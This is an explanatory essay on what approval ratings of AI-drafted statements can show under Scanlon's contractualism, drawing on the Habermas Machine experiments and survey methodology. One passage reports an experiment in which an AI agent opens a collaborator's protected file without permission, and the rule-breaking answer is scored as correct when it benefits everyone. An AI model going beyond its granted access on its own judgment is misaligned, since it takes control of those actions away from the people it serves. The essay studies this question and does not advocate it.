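# Do high approval ratings show that no one would reject an AI-drafted statement?

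## AI-drafted statements, agreement scales and the inference at issue

An AI-drafted statement is a view or principle that a language model puts into words and a group of people then rates. Researchers began testing such statements around 2022 as a way to help people with different opinions find common ground. Others have since used language models to draft "constitutions" for AI systems, which are lists of principles that developers train a model to follow, and have asked people to rate those drafts too. Raters usually use an agreement scale that runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". High ratings can lead readers to conclude that everybody could accept the statement. Contractualism, a family of theories in moral philosophy, sets a similar test for principles, which is that no one could reasonably reject them.

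In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups of people in the UK political questions and had each person write a short opinion. One group of five considered whether the government should subsidize house prices. Four were in favour, with reservations. One wanted priorities such as the NHS funded first, two wanted help limited to people in work, and one tied the case to low wages. The fourth participant rejected the idea outright, arguing that prices find their own level and that people would lose the incentive to work hard and save. A language model then drafted a statement for the group. It begins "We believe that the government should subsidize house prices" and omits the fourth participant's objection. It restricts the help to people who have jobs and claim no benefits, in wording taken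 almost entirely from the third participant.

Suppose that all five people now tick "agree" or "somewhat agree", which would not be rare. In 40.8% of the rounds in which a group started out divided, the researchers' main model produced at least one statement that everyone in the group at least somewhat agreed with. The question is what we can infer from these ratings about the fourth participant.

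The fourth participant may have changed their mind. But they may also have read "we believe" as a report of what the group thinks, and agreed that the report was fair. Or they may value hard work, and so have liked the conditions about employment and found the rest tolerable. Or they may have agreed because the text read well and they had more statements to rate, with about a minute for each. The tick would be the same in each case. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present such a statement as a unanimous view and so misrepresent the minority.

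### How seven answers become one percentage

The five people filled in a Likert item, a question that respondents answer on an ordered scale, named after the American psychologist Rensis Likert. In this experiment the scale had seven points: strongly disagree (1), disagree, somewhat disagree, neutral (4), somewhat agree, agree, strongly agree (7). The numbers give the order of the answers. They don't show that the step from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" is as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", although anyone who averages the ratings assumes that it is.

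An approval rate avoids this by counting any answer from 5 to 7 as an endorsement and reporting the share of respondents who endorse. It doesn't measure how strongly people agree, so a group in which everyone somewhat agrees and a group in which everyone strongly agrees both score 100%.

That leaves the people who took neither side. Here are invented ratings from 20 people, on a seven-point scale with an added "don't know" box, under three ways of counting:

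| | Everyone counted | "Don't know" dropped | "Don't know" and "neutral" dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing side (6 somewhat agree, 4 agree, 2 strongly agree) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Neutral | 4 | 4 | – |
| Disagreeing side (1 somewhat disagree, 1 strongly disagree) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't know | 2 | – | – |
| People in the denominator | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| **Approval rate** | **60%** | **67%** | **86%** |

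The answers are the same across the columns. A stricter analyst who did not count "somewhat agree" as approval would get 30%, and one who reported the share of people who did not disagree would get 90%.

These choices matter most when there is a threshold for agreement. *Development of the ChatGPT, Generative Artificial Intelligence and Natural Large Language Models* (2023) is a plan for writing reporting guidelines by expert vote. It gives experts an "unable/unwilling to answer" option and treats 80% as strong agreement. In the invented ratings above, only the last column would meet that threshold.

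Bakker and colleagues calculate approval as in that last column. They divide the number of ratings above 4 by the number above 4 plus the number below 4, which leaves out neutral answers entirely. In one of their published examples, a weaker version of their model proposed banning smoking in the home if children are present, and the four participants answered neutral, agree, disagree and neutral. The formula gives 50% approval, although only 25% of the group agreed. Bakker and colleagues suggest that "consent" may be a better name for this measure, but that word is too strong, since one "agree" and three neutrals would give 100%. Their measure of unanimity is stricter because it requires everyone to at least somewhat agree. Their scale also had no "don't know" option, so a participant without a view had little choice but to tick "neutral" and be left out of the approval rate.

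### What the percentage measures

Even when everyone counts approval in the same way, the approval rate may not measure what readers think it does. This is a problem of construct validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) follows the classic definition, which says that a measure is valid to the degree that it supports appropriate inferences about some underlying attribute. Validity therefore depends on the inference, so the same ratings might be good evidence that people like one draft better than another but poor evidence that nobody could reasonably reject it.

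*The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) separates construct validity from the narrower question of whether a procedure carries out the measurement that the researcher specified. For some reported support for AI-drafted statements, that narrower question comes first. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), the 100 participants never saw the statements that a model generated from their answers, so the ratings are a model's predictions, though they may be good ones.

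When people do tick boxes, their answers contain both random and systematic error. Random error, such as a slip of the mouse or the effect of a passing mood, scatters answers around a person's real view, while systematic error pushes them in one direction. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines the use of language models as judges, links random error to reliability, meaning consistency when the same procedure is repeated, and systematic error to validity. Adding respondents averages out random error in a mean rating but does not reduce systematic error, so the estimate becomes more precise but remains biased.

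Noise in individual ratings can hide real unanimity. If five people all agree with a statement, but each has an independent 10% chance of rating it "neutral" or below, the group will look unanimous only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A general tendency to agree can also make a group look unanimous when it isn't.

Bakker and colleagues checked for random error by having every participant rate every statement twice in the same session. They compared the two sets of ratings using Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a match no better than chance. They excluded anyone who scored below 0.6, nearly a third of participants, which left 1,164 of 1,687 people. This filter removes careless raters, but not people who lean toward agreement both times.

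Good prose may raise agreement ratings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through "superficial fluency or verbosity", and Bakker and colleagues say they don't know exactly why people preferred their main model's statements, which also drew more ratings of "excellent quality". Agreement ratings do respond to content, though. When the model silently left out some participants' opinions, those participants' agreement was about half a point lower on the seven-point scale, while their ratings of quality barely moved. This comparison can't show how much style or politeness had already raised everyone's agreement ratings.

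### The contractualist standard and its appeal

T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles "that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement."

People who choose values for AI systems are drawn to this sort of test because their users disagree about morality and will go on disagreeing. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that the central challenge is to find fair principles that people endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true moral principles. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, give another reason to value contractualism, which is that settling principles through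 a fair process prevents one party from dominating the others by imposing its view. Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?*, criticize the more familiar aims of following human intentions, or of being helpful, honest and harmless, for not taking the need for justification seriously. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues, in nearly Scanlon's words, that developers should justify an AI system's goals and standards to each stakeholder on grounds that none can reasonably reject. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, draw a similar standard from the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, holding that norms are legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to them in free and reasoned discussion.

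All of this concerns what people *could* agree to under good conditions, and Levine and colleagues concede that we can seldom work that out in complex cases. Ratings from actual people are quick and cheap to collect by comparison, so it is understandable that someone would use them.

In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn people's written values and reasons into a ten-principle constitution, and had 51 people compare it with one from an older method. Among other qualities, they openly used a five-point Likert item to measure "consensus", which they define as whether a pluralistic community could reasonably accept the constitution, an idea they draw from John Rawls. A rater who ticks "agree" is predicting that other people could reasonably accept the constitution, which is different from accepting it personally. The new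 constitution's win rate on consensus was 71%, but that excludes 16 ties, and only 25 of the 51 people (49%) rated it higher. Bell and colleagues are more careful about how the result should be used. They call it a candidate and say that developers should check it with stakeholders before using it.

### From a tick to the absence of reasonable grounds for rejection

Between the rating and the contractualist conclusion lie several separate claims. For the fourth participant in the housing group they would be:

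1. The fourth participant ticked "somewhat agree".
2. The fourth participant agrees with the statement.
3. The agreement would survive a proper look at reasons, consequences and alternatives (reflective agreement).
4. The fourth participant would accept the policy when it applies and may cost something (binding acceptance).
5. The fourth participant has no reasonable ground to reject it.

**What an "agree" rating can reflect.** Some people tend to agree with an assertion whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Researchers check for it with opposite-keyed items, which reword a question so that agreeing means the opposite of what it meant before. People may also drift toward a text because it is the proposal on the table, and experiments that show a draft to some people and withhold it from others can detect this anchoring. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for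 teaching consensus-finding, scores a statement's quality separately from its popularity, because a vague statement such as "the wage should be fair" may win high support while settling very little. Two people can both agree with it and have quite different wages in mind. People can also sincerely agree with a statement without believing it. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the aim of the Habermas Machine, a successor to the system of Bakker and colleagues, as "common ground", meaning propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs.

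**From agreeing to agreeing on reflection.** *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that preferences change as people learn and reconsider, and treats the preferences researchers collect as information about what people care about, not as the final authority. Testing whether agreement survives reflection means asking the same people again after time has passed or after they have seen arguments and alternatives. Alternatives can matter a great deal. When Bell and colleagues had a separate group of 50 people rate principles one at a time, average personal agreement was 4.57 out of 5 for the older method's constitution and 4.44 for the new one's, with no significant difference. But when the first group saw the two constitutions side by side, 41 of the 51 people personally preferred the new one. The two groups did different tasks, and Bell and colleagues think a constitution is more than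 the sum of its parts. Still, the ratings alone would not have shown that four in five people would prefer the new constitution in a direct comparison.

**From reflection to binding acceptance.** The five participants' ratings had no effect on house prices. Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. To learn whether approval carries over to binding choices, researchers have to compare people's ratings with what they choose when the choice has consequences for them, such as a vote that counts or a payment.

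**From acceptance to no reasonable ground for rejection.** Acceptance doesn't show that no one has reasonable grounds to reject a statement, because people can accept things they have good grounds to refuse, through resignation or because they haven't noticed the cost. They can also refuse things on bad grounds. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* imagines a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories. Their approval is sincere, but the copyright holders may still reasonably reject the arrangement. Asking people for their objections helps because it brings out reasons that an agreement scale can't record. Beltoft and colleagues would go further and print minority versions of a contested provision inside the constitution. But somebody then has to weigh the objections, which is philosophical work that a survey doesn't do. *A Contractualist Argumentation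 Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) explains that Scanlon's test admits only certain kinds of reason and requires comparing different individuals' reasons.

Even a complete chain for the fourth participant would cover only one of the people the principle affects, and "no one" refers to all of them. If one person in twenty has a reasonable objection to a policy, a random group of five will include no such person about 77% of the time.

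## What endorsement would have to show under the contractualist standard

Scanlon set out his test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) and has kept revising it. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement, actual or hypothetical. He meant that morality rests on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles. People can have such reasons without noticing them, and so fail to report them on an agreement scale.

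### How the test works

For Scanlon, a principle is a general claim that certain considerations are good enough reasons for acting in a certain way in certain circumstances. He tests principles rather than single acts because people have to live with the general effects. A sacrifice that is minor once may be a heavy burden if someone has to make it every week. People also have reason to want assurance that others won't intrude on them, beyond their reason to avoid each intrusion. The philosopher Liam Murphy rejects this approach. He argues that moral theorists shouldn't proceed as if they were passing laws, because the effects a principle would have if people accepted it are not morally relevant. His objection has less force for AI-drafted statements that propose actual policies, since a government could enforce those.

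To apply the test, we imagine what would happen if people adopted one set of principles or another. Each set would give people different lives, which Scanlon calls "standpoints", and a person can object to the burdens of the standpoint they would occupy. The objection must concern what happens to people, so the loss of a rare landscape doesn't count in itself. It must also be the objector's own, and generic, so that anyone in that position would have it, whatever their tastes. Suikkanen's *Contractualism* gives physical harm, poverty and the loss of free choice as examples. Disrespect can also be a burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Contractualism* points out that someone could reject a principle that allocates hardship by race even if a random allocation would cause them just as much hardship.

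Having an objection to a principle isn't enough to reasonably reject it. If the principle burdens me, but every alternative would burden somebody else more, I should withdraw my objection. A rejection is reasonable when I have sufficient reason for it, given that I am also looking for principles that others couldn't reasonably reject.

The contractualist standard compares objections in pairs, one person's against another's. In Scanlon's best-known example, millions of people are watching a football match when equipment in the transmitter room falls on a man called Jones and gives him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. A utilitarian who adds up the viewers' lost enjoyment may have to leave Jones where he is. Scanlon compares Jones's pain with the most that any single viewer would lose, and Jones's objection is obviously stronger.

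### A principle with 95% approval

On a hypothetical island with 100 residents, the power station can't meet demand on winter evenings. A language model drafts a rule that the operator should cut off the outermost houses first. Five people live in those houses, and each would go without heat or light for four hours every winter evening. Rotating the cuts would be less efficient, but each resident would lose power for only 20 minutes an evening. The other 95 residents agree with the draft, and these five disagree.

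| Minutes without power each evening | Outermost houses first | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five | 240 | 20 |
| Each of the other 95 | 0 | 20 |
| Total for the island | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Most that any one person loses | 240 | 20 |

The five can reasonably reject the draft. Each of them would lose four hours an evening under it, but under rotation nobody would lose more than 20 minutes. Rotation takes more time in total, but no resident experiences the total. Over 100 winter evenings, each of the five would spend 400 hours in the cold and dark under the draft, while each resident would spend about 33 hours under rotation.

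This reasoning did not use the ratings, because ratings measure attitudes and the test concerns reasons. If the five were proud, self-sacrificing people who agreed to go without, the draft would have 100% approval, but they would have the same grounds for rejecting it. Suikkanen explains that Scanlon wrote about what people could reasonably reject, rather than what they accept, partly because of cases like this. Self-sacrificing people may accept principles that are very bad for them, and a test based on acceptance would then make it right to treat them badly. Scanlon's other reason is that people disagree so much about morality that there may be no principles everyone would accept.

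An approval rate also depends on how many people are on each side. If another 900 people moved into the middle of the island and agreed with the draft, approval would rise to 99.5%, but the five people's complaint would be no weaker. It might be stronger, since there would be more people to share the cuts.

The residents rated one text, but the strength of an objection depends on the alternatives. Suppose rotation is technically impossible and the only other option is to cut power to a clinic where patients depend on ventilators. The five would then have to withdraw their objection, even though the draft is the same. Or suppose a cheap battery could prevent the cuts altogether. Then someone might reasonably reject rotation too.

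Unlike most surveys, the island survey reached everyone, but no survey can include future people, whom the test also covers. A survey also always yields a percentage, whereas Scanlon allows that some questions about whether a reason is sufficient may have no definite answer. For example, four hours is easy to compare with 20 minutes but might be harder to compare with three hours.

### When nobody knows who will lose

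The operator could instead draw five houses by lot at the start of winter, with one resident in each. Before the draw, every resident would face a 5% chance of losing 240 minutes an evening, an expected loss of 12 minutes. Under rotation, each would lose 20 minutes. All 100 could sensibly approve of the lottery, and five of them would then be in the cold for 240 minutes every evening that winter.

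Contractualists disagree about such cases. Ex-post contractualists assess a principle by what it does to particular people, so the five losers can reject the lottery. Ex-ante contractualists assess it by the prospects it gives each person beforehand, discounting each burden by how unlikely it is, so they would probably accept the lottery.

Suikkanen describes an example that Scanlon used to support the ex-post view. A health policy makes a few randomly chosen people undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments to benefit everyone else. If the benefit is worth 100 to a person, undergoing the experiments is worth −1,000, and the chance of being chosen is one in a thousand, the policy has an expected value of 98.9 for each person. The policy may look attractive to everyone in advance, but it seems plainly wrong.

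An example from the philosopher Johann Frick supports the ex-ante view. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 0.999 chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.001 chance of dying. Ex-post contractualists have to choose the first vaccine, because about 1,000 children would die with the second and death is a worse burden than a paralysed leg. But most people would want the second vaccine for their own child. Suikkanen thinks the dispute between the two views is still open.

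On the ex-ante view, if all 100 residents understood the odds and approved before the draw, that would be decent evidence that the lottery gave each of them acceptable prospects. The same approval wouldn't show whether the outcome is acceptable for the five who lose, which is what matters on the ex-post view.

### Would it help if the numbers counted?

Derek Parfit, a sympathetic critic of Scanlon, thought that Scanlon should let the number of people affected count. In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, he imagines doctors choosing whom to treat. In one case, Jack will die at 30 without treatment and the other patients will live to 70. The doctors can give Jack 40 more years or give each of the others five. Parfit finds it fairly plausible that they should treat Jack, even if there are twenty others. In a second case, everyone will die at 30 without treatment. The doctors can give Jack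 40 more years, or give Jack and each of the others five. Pairwise comparison favours giving Jack the 40 years, even against a million other people, because no one else stands to lose as much as he does. Parfit calls this conclusion clearly false. He thinks seven others, or perhaps fewer, would be enough to justify giving everyone five years.

Scanlon lets the number of people affected break ties between equal burdens, and he suggests that it also matters when one burden is not much smaller than another. Parfit wants to go further and let people object on behalf of a group, while giving stronger claims to those who are worse off.

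This would bring the test only slightly closer to an approval rate. To apply Parfit's version, we would need to know how many people bear a burden, how large it is and how badly off they already are. An approval rate contains none of this information. On the island, the five would be much worse off than everyone else under the draft, as Jack is in the first case, so they would probably still have the stronger claim.

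### Disagreement without a reasonable ground

Suppose the operator now asks the residents whether they approve of rotation. The 95 who would have had uninterrupted power under the draft all oppose rotation, which leaves it with 5% approval. But if the draft is the only alternative, none of the 95 can reasonably reject rotation, since 20 minutes without power is a small burden compared with the four hours that the draft would impose on someone else. So endorsement is neither sufficient for passing Scanlon's test (95% approved of the draft) nor necessary (95% opposed rotation).

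Gerald Gaus, another philosopher in this tradition, would not have set the 95 aside so quickly. He held that every citizen must have sufficient reason to prefer a principle to having no principle at all in that area. The reasons that count are those that follow from the citizen's own values, so long as other people can make sense of them. Suppose one resident sincerely believes that the people in the outermost houses are newcomers who deserve no help, and would rather have no rule than share power with them. On Gaus's view, that resident could block rotation. Scanlon objects that this shows no respect for people "whose need for aid is dismissed simply because some people think them unworthy".

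Scanlon's answer seems right for the island, but it is a moral position and some contractualists reject it. On Gaus's version, sincere disagreement comes much closer to a ground for rejection. Even on that version, a low rating for rotation wouldn't be a veto, because the resident might rate rotation below the draft and still prefer it to no rule.

### Why ask people at all?

Ratings can still be evidence about the reasons people have. The best argument for collecting them is that people usually know their own burdens better than whoever is drafting the principle. The island's residents know that people live in the outermost houses and that one of those households has a newborn baby, but a model drafting the rule might not.

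Dissent is the most useful part of the data. In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) says that a poll can't settle a philosophical question, following Socrates, who refused to let a vote decide whether doing injustice is worse than suffering it. But Scanlon thinks we should still ask why people disagree with us and whether their reasons are good grounds for changing our minds.

For example, suppose that a rule severely burdens five people in every hundred, and the drafters don't know who they are. Four of the five disagree with the rule, and so do 10% of the other people, but only because they dislike it. Someone who disagrees then has about a 30% chance of being severely burdened, against about 1% for someone who doesn't. Most of the people who disagree have no strong ground for rejection, but an interviewer who spoke to all of them would find four of the five people who do.

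Ratings also guard against theorists mistaking their own preferences for the outcome of a hypothetical agreement. A theorist can easily claim that everyone would agree to almost any principle under fair conditions, particularly one the theorist likes. When a quarter of actual people strongly disagree, the theorist has to explain why. The dissenters may be misinformed or selfish, in which case the theorist can say so and give evidence, but the theorist may also have overlooked a burden.

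### Adapted preferences and unseen consequences

People with the heaviest burdens may be the least likely to complain. Philosophers call preferences "adaptive" when people have adjusted them to fit what they can expect to get. Someone who has lived in the outermost house for years, with unreliable power every winter, may no longer think of warm evenings as something to ask for, and may tick "agree" quite contentedly.

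Survey answers seem open to this kind of influence. Scanlon discusses work by the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, who found that American women's reported happiness fell between the early 1970s and 2006, in absolute terms and relative to men's. He notes that the women may not have been worse off, but may have come to hope for more and so judged their lives by a higher standard. If higher hopes can lower people's ratings of their lives, lower hopes can presumably raise them. Scanlon's discussion shows only that this explanation of the trend is possible.

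Adaptation would weaken ratings where we most need them. In the invented survey above, suppose that only one of the five burdened people disagrees, instead of four. A dissenter's chance of being severely burdened then falls from 30% to about 10%, while the chance for someone who doesn't disagree rises to about 4%, barely below the 5% we would have assumed without asking anybody.

People can also approve because they don't know what will happen to them. A resident may not realise that the operator counts their house among the outermost. And some losses matter even if the person never finds out. Scanlon imagines that his friends are only pretending to like him and meet every week to laugh at him. He has good reason not to want this, but he would rate his friendships highly if asked.

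Other consequences appear only when we think about living under a principle for a long time. In another of Parfit's examples, Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. Parfit thought that Scanlon's test would require Grey to give it up. Scanlon replies that we have to consider the principle's general effects. Everyone would have to surrender an organ whenever someone else could benefit more from it, and White couldn't count on keeping Grey's organ, because a third person might have a better claim. Scanlon thinks this leaves White without sufficient reason to reject a principle that lets people keep their organs, though he grants that others may dispute this. A survey respondent with a minute to rate "people should donate organs to those who would benefit more" is unlikely to think of these effects.

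Generic reasons can help us avoid the problem of adaptation. We can ask what reason anyone in the outermost house would have to object, even if the person living there doesn't mind the cold. Four hours without heating in winter is an obvious reason. But whoever works out these reasons may know very little about life in that house, and may also be tempted to dismiss any inconvenient "agree" as adaptation. They should have evidence of the burden that doesn't depend on the rating, such as the length of the power cuts or the temperature indoors.

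### How two recent AI proposals represent rejection

An AI system that reasons in a contractualist way must represent people's objections, and two recent proposals do this without approval ratings.

Levine and colleagues start from a different ideal. They treat a contract as an agreement that self-interested people join freely because each expects to do better than they would outside it. They mention reasonable rejection only in a footnote, as another objective that their approach could use. One way they suggest of measuring the value of an arrangement is the Nash product, which comes from bargaining theory:

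Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N

Each Δu is one person's gain compared with having no agreement. If anyone gains nothing, the product is zero, which gives each person some protection. But once everyone gains something, the number of people on each side matters a great deal. Suppose the island's draft rule gives each of the 95 a gain of 4 and each of the five a gain of 1, while rotation gives everyone 3. The product for the draft is about three billion times larger than the product for rotation. Pairwise comparison favours rotation, because each of the five does 2 units worse under the draft, while each of the 95 does only 1 unit worse under rotation. So an AI system that maximized this product could choose a rule that fails Scanlon's test.

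An AI system can seldom work out the ideal contract, so Levine and colleagues propose that it choose among approximations that take less computation, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation, depending on the stakes and how unusual the case is. In an experiment, they prompted language models to reason in these ways about 240 cases. In one case, an AI agent can't reach a research collaborator and must decide whether to open the collaborator's protected file without permission. In the harder half of the cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone. The models were nearly always accurate when they simulated a negotiation, but they did badly on the harder cases when they followed rules.

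"Accurate" here means matching the answers that the researchers had assigned. They chose those answers by asking what would be to everyone's benefit, and the bargaining prompt told the models to do the same, so that prompt's high score is not very surprising. The experiment shows that a model can follow this style of reasoning, but nobody asked actual collaborators whether they would mind. Levine and colleagues do recommend actual bargaining for novel situations involving many parties, and they suggest collecting the public's views on existing or proposed rules online.

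*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* stays closer to Scanlon. Its software builds a separate argument from each person's reasons for or against an action, gives each argument a weight and follows the strongest one, however many weaker ones oppose it. In the worked example, a home assistant must decide whether to tell someone that another person, perhaps their partner, has secretly smoked a cigarette. The smoker's privacy has a weight of 3 and the other person's interest in making informed choices has a weight of 2, so the assistant keeps quiet, and it would do the same if ten more people each had an opposing interest of weight 2.

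The weights don't come from approval ratings either. According to the paper, designers would in practice assign them or infer them from context. The paper acknowledges that the link between the ordering of arguments and reasonable rejection "remains informal" and that people could manipulate the outcome by changing their stated preferences.

The framework is also vulnerable to adaptation. It discards any reason whose weight in the person's own values falls below a threshold (2 in the example). If the smoker were so used to surveillance that they gave privacy a weight of only 1, the software would never build the privacy argument, and the assistant would tell the partner. This is hard to reconcile with generic reasons, because anyone in the smoker's position has some reason to want privacy, even if this smoker has stopped caring about it. Asking the smoker to rate how much disclosure would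 harm them would supply the missing weight more directly than asking whether they agree with a disclosure rule, but someone who has adapted might give a low rating too.

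## Ratings collected in AI consensus experiments

The best-known approval ratings for AI-drafted statements come from Google DeepMind's experiments with the Habermas Machine, in which 5,734 people in the UK took part. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024) describes the experiments.

### How the Habermas Machine arrives at a statement

Participants work in groups of up to five and never talk to each other directly. Tessler and colleagues describe a round, which takes about 15 minutes:

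1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the best ones.
4. The participants rank the statements they are shown, and the winner goes back to the group.
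5. Each person writes a critique of the winner. The system drafts revised statements in the same way, and the participants rank those too.
6. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Step 3 is a simulated election. The first model might write 32 candidate statements, more than anyone would want to read, so the second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, votes on each person's behalf. The researchers counted the votes with the Schulze method, under which a statement that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote always wins.

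Rankings don't show how strongly people object to a statement. Suppose four people slightly prefer statement A to statement B, while a fifth finds A intolerable and B acceptable. A wins by four votes to one. The earlier system of Bakker and colleagues could be set to favour the least satisfied person, and would then probably have chosen B. Tessler and colleagues switched to rankings because they doubted that strength of preference can be compared between people, and because people could gain influence by exaggerating. Those are good reasons when designing a voting system, but Scanlon's test requires comparing the size of different people's burdens, which rankings don't record.

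### What the participants endorsed

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators, and rated the AI's clearer, more informative and less biased. The mediators were untrained people from the same pool as the participants, so we can't infer from this result how the system would compare with a professional. Participants approved of revised statements more than first drafts, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort people had put in by then.

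Most of these ratings are comparisons between texts. Someone who dislikes both the AI's statement and the mediator's can still say which is better, and can likewise choose between a first draft and a revision while disliking both. Tessler and colleagues also report that the AI's statements drew higher levels of endorsement. Endorsement is more relevant, but it is only a first step towards showing that no one has reasonable grounds to reject the statement.

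In surveys after the sessions, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view, and they usually felt that they had influenced the outcome. This is evidence against the worry that people went along with the group because they felt they had to. The group statements also represented minorities fairly by one measure. The researchers compared the meaning of the statements with that of the individual opinions, and found that the first drafts reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers. The statements revised after the critiques gave the minority more weight than its share of the group.

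The researchers separately measured whether participants came to believe what they endorsed, by asking for their positions on the question before and after the deliberation. Groups ended up less divided, so some people changed their minds. But a person can endorse the group's statement without changing their own position, as the fourth participant in the housing group might have done.

Tessler and colleagues suggest that this could also happen through what political theorists call "meta-consensus", where people accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, without fully agreeing with its content. For example, people often accept the result of an election that their side lost. Any endorsements of this kind would be evidence that people thought the procedure was fair, but only weak evidence about whether anyone had strong grounds to object to the statement itself.

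People may also be wrong about how fairly the process treated them. The model that predicts rankings could be less accurate for someone who writes in non-standard English, and the simulated election could then count a vote they wouldn't have cast. Tessler and colleagues raise this problem and suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them. Without such a check, participants who endorse the outcome because they respect the process are trusting a step they can't see.

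### Choosing the statement that people will approve of

When Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each one contributed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. The statements did well largely because the system had picked them from a larger set as likely to do well. Bakker and colleagues had similarly chosen the best of 16 candidates according to predicted ratings.

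Selection of this kind raises everything that makes people tick "agree", including things that have nothing to do with whether they accept the content. We can estimate the size of the effect. Suppose that the ratings of the candidates follow a bell curve, and that a quarter of the variance comes from pleasing wording and the rest from content, independently of each other. The best of 16 random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A quarter of that gain comes from wording:

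0.25 × 1.77 ≈ 0.44 standard deviations

The gain grows with the number of candidates, but ever more slowly:

| Number of candidates | Expected gain in rating (standard deviations) | Part due to wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.44 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.52 |

Suppose that on a seven-point scale the average candidate would get a rating of 4 ("neutral"), with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The best of 16 would then get about 5.06, just above "somewhat agree". Without the contribution of wording, it would get about 4.79. Most of the improvement therefore comes from better content, but wording is enough to raise the average rating past 5, the threshold between neutrality and endorsement.

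The quarter is an assumption, since nobody has measured the true share. The calculation also treats the ratings as known in advance, but the system has to predict them. If its predictions had a correlation of 0.5 with the real ratings, and the errors were unrelated to wording, both gains would be half as large. However, selection also happens earlier, because the researchers trained the drafting model on statements that people had rated as high in quality. Even an average candidate therefore comes from a model trained to write in a way people like.

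In the Habermas Machine experiments, people rated the winning statements themselves, so their ratings could correct the model if it had overestimated a statement. Their ratings can't correct for pleasing wording in the same way, because the wording really does please them.

When the same model both selects a statement and judges it, a statement that the model mistakenly rates highly counts as a success. An experiment in *Generative Social Choice*, by Sara Fish and colleagues, illustrates this. They took random groups of four people and used a language model to predict how each person would rate AI-drafted statements and the four statements the group had written. An AI draft won if its lowest predicted rating in the group was higher than the lowest predicted rating of every human statement. A single AI draft won 61.1% of the time, and the best of four AI drafts won 79.0% of the time.

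The single draft's 61.1% and the best-of-four's 79.0% should be compared with different baselines. If AI drafts were no better than human ones, a single draft would come first out of five statements 20% of the time, and the best of four drafts would come first out of eight statements half the time. So the single draft beat chance by 41 percentage points and the best of four by 29. Judging by the predicted ratings, the AI drafts were better in both comparisons, but much of the increase is what we would expect from having more attempts.

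Selection can also favour vagueness, since a candidate statement may win by leaving out whatever people disagree about. Leaving things out changes the content, so the calculation above would include its effect in the three quarters that looked like real improvement. Tessler and colleagues found that the Habermas Machine's statements for small groups were informative, but they warn that scaling the procedure to large groups and optimizing for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

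### Should agreement be the goal?

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), examines the Habermas Machine from the standpoint of deliberative democracy, the theory that political decisions should rest on public reasoning among free and equal citizens. He argues that the machine's design overemphasizes the desirability of agreement, confines participation to a private space, and reduces people to producing opinions and evaluating texts. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but holds that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation.

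Tessler and colleagues answer the first objection by saying that common ground doesn't have to be a shared opinion. It can also clarify what people disagree about, in the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". They also intend the system's statements as proposals for people to criticize, revise and then approve or reject, not as binding policies.

This is a reasonable defence of the system, but it makes the approval ratings harder to interpret. If the housing group had received the statement "Most of us support subsidies, but one of us thinks they would weaken the incentive to work," all five could strongly agree, since it accurately describes the group. The approval rate would be 100%, but the fourth participant would oppose the subsidies as much as before.

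Tessler and colleagues point out that people who write to a machine, without an audience, may feel freer to say what they really think. This could bring out objections that a shy person would not raise in a discussion. But people who never meet may also never learn how a policy would burden the others. They see a blend of everyone's opinions, in which a burden that one person described vividly may be reduced to half a sentence. Contractualism requires people to take each other's reasons into account, which is harder when they read a summary than when they talk to each other.

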